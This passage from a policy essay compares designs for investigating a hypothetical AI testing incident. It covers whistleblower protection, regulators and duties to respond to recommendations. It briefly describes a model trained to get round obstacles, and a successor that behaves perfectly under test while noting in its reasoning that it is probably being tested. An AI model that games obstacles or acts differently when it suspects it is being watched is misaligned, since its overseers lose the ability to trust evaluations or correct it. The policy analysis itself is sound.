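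Suppose next that an engineer had warned a manager about the server a month earlier. If the regulator questions her, her answer could help prove that the company knew of the danger, so its lawyers will advise her to keep it short. She has less to fear from the separate investigator, but only if the law keeps her interview from prosecutors and protects her from dismissal. If the developer has preserved the model, either body can rerun the test and learn a good deal without her. If the regulator approved the developer's testing plan in the spring, it also has the difficulty of judging whether its own approval was a mistake.

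The inquiry finds that the server was badly configured, some of the test's tasks were impossible, and training had rewarded the model for getting round obstacles. Under any of the designs, the developer fixes the server in a day and the tasks in a week, because both repairs are easy and the publicity is bad. Retraining the model to correct the last fault would delay its release by two months.

If there is only a separate investigator, the developer can release the model without responding to the recommendation to retrain it. The regulator can order the developer to retrain, but others that train their models the same way may be free to continue until the regulator writes a general rule, which could take years. If a response is required, the developer has to give a reason for not retraining. It replies that a successor due in six weeks will make retraining unnecessary. This is more useful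 than silence because the investigator can check the claim and publish what it finds. But if the claim proves wrong, nobody can compel the developer to retrain, and the recommendation has to wait for Congress, like the one on ADS-B In.

The final check could fail under all three designs. Investigators might give the successor the same test and see it behave perfectly, but find that it wrote in its reasoning that this was probably a test. Neither a subpoena nor a fine can establish how it would have behaved if it had not suspected one.

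A more practical remedy for the stalled retraining would be to join the third design to a regulator that never sees the interviews. The regulator would have to announce, within a fixed time, whether it will order what the developer has refused, and justify a decision to do nothing. The investigator could say publicly whether it agreed. Britain's arrangement for self-driving vehicles could work this way if its regulations add the duty to respond.
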